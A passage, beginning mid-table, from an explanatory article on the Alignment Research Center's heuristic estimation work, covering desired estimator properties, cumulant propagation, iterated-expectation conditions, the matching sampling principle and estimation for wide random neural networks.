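| Also, w is 1 whenever u and v differ | 1/4, or 0.25 |

In the third row, a correct observation makes the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen to any estimator, and that someone who chooses arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

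### Properties sought and obstacles found

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have:

- It gives a constant its own value.
- Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates, and the same holds for multiples.
- If an argument proves that a quantity is not negative, the estimate isn't negative either.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it.
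- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate for XY is the product of the estimates for X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, *cumulant propagation*, has every property except the third. It goes through a calculation step by step and tracks averages, covariances and relationships among larger groups of quantities. It treats any relationship it doesn't track as 0.

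Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z, but the estimator has not tracked the covariance of X and Z. If it treats the missing value as 0, its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A more sensible missing value of 0.81 would give 0.42. This repair works for covariances, but the researchers knew of no repair for relationships among larger groups of variables that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard information and could break the rule for sums.

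Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no digits known, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the correct total, 78. Before the estimator is given the first proof, its expected value for the next estimate should still be 90.

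An estimator could satisfy this rule by treating questions about its own output as a special case. They therefore also consider a condition on its actual errors. If Y is a quantity from a known distribution and f(Y) is its estimate, the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X should be 0. This has the same form as Kosoy's condition, but X ranges over a few chosen predictors instead of every efficient test. Even so, they prove that for products of normally distributed quantities, computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form can be #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle.

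### Competing with random sampling

The usual way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on random inputs. This works badly for rare events. *Competing with sampling* describes a warning system that triggers only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of a warning directly would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability from about three million samples and multiply the results.

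In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind this work, made outperforming random sampling its main goal. *ARC progress update matching sampling* describes this goal as more concrete than the earlier ones and closer to useful applications. ARC conjectures that an estimator with enough advice about a model's structure can match random sampling in mean squared error, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. Like Kosoy's first existence theorem, the conjecture leaves open how to find the advice.

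The first results followed in 2026. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues report methods that are competitive with sampling on several kinds of random problem, including counting the solutions to random logical formulas and calculating permanents. Permanents are sums of products of a matrix's entries, and had been among the obstacles in 2022.

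ARC also studied neural networks with random weights and many units in each layer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates such a network's average output without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice. The published code uses cumulant propagation, which can give negative estimates for squares. ARC then opened a contest to improve on its algorithms, which Hilton, Christiano and Wu describe in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with at least $100,000 in prizes. They compare random networks to the base case in a proof by induction, and expect the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder.
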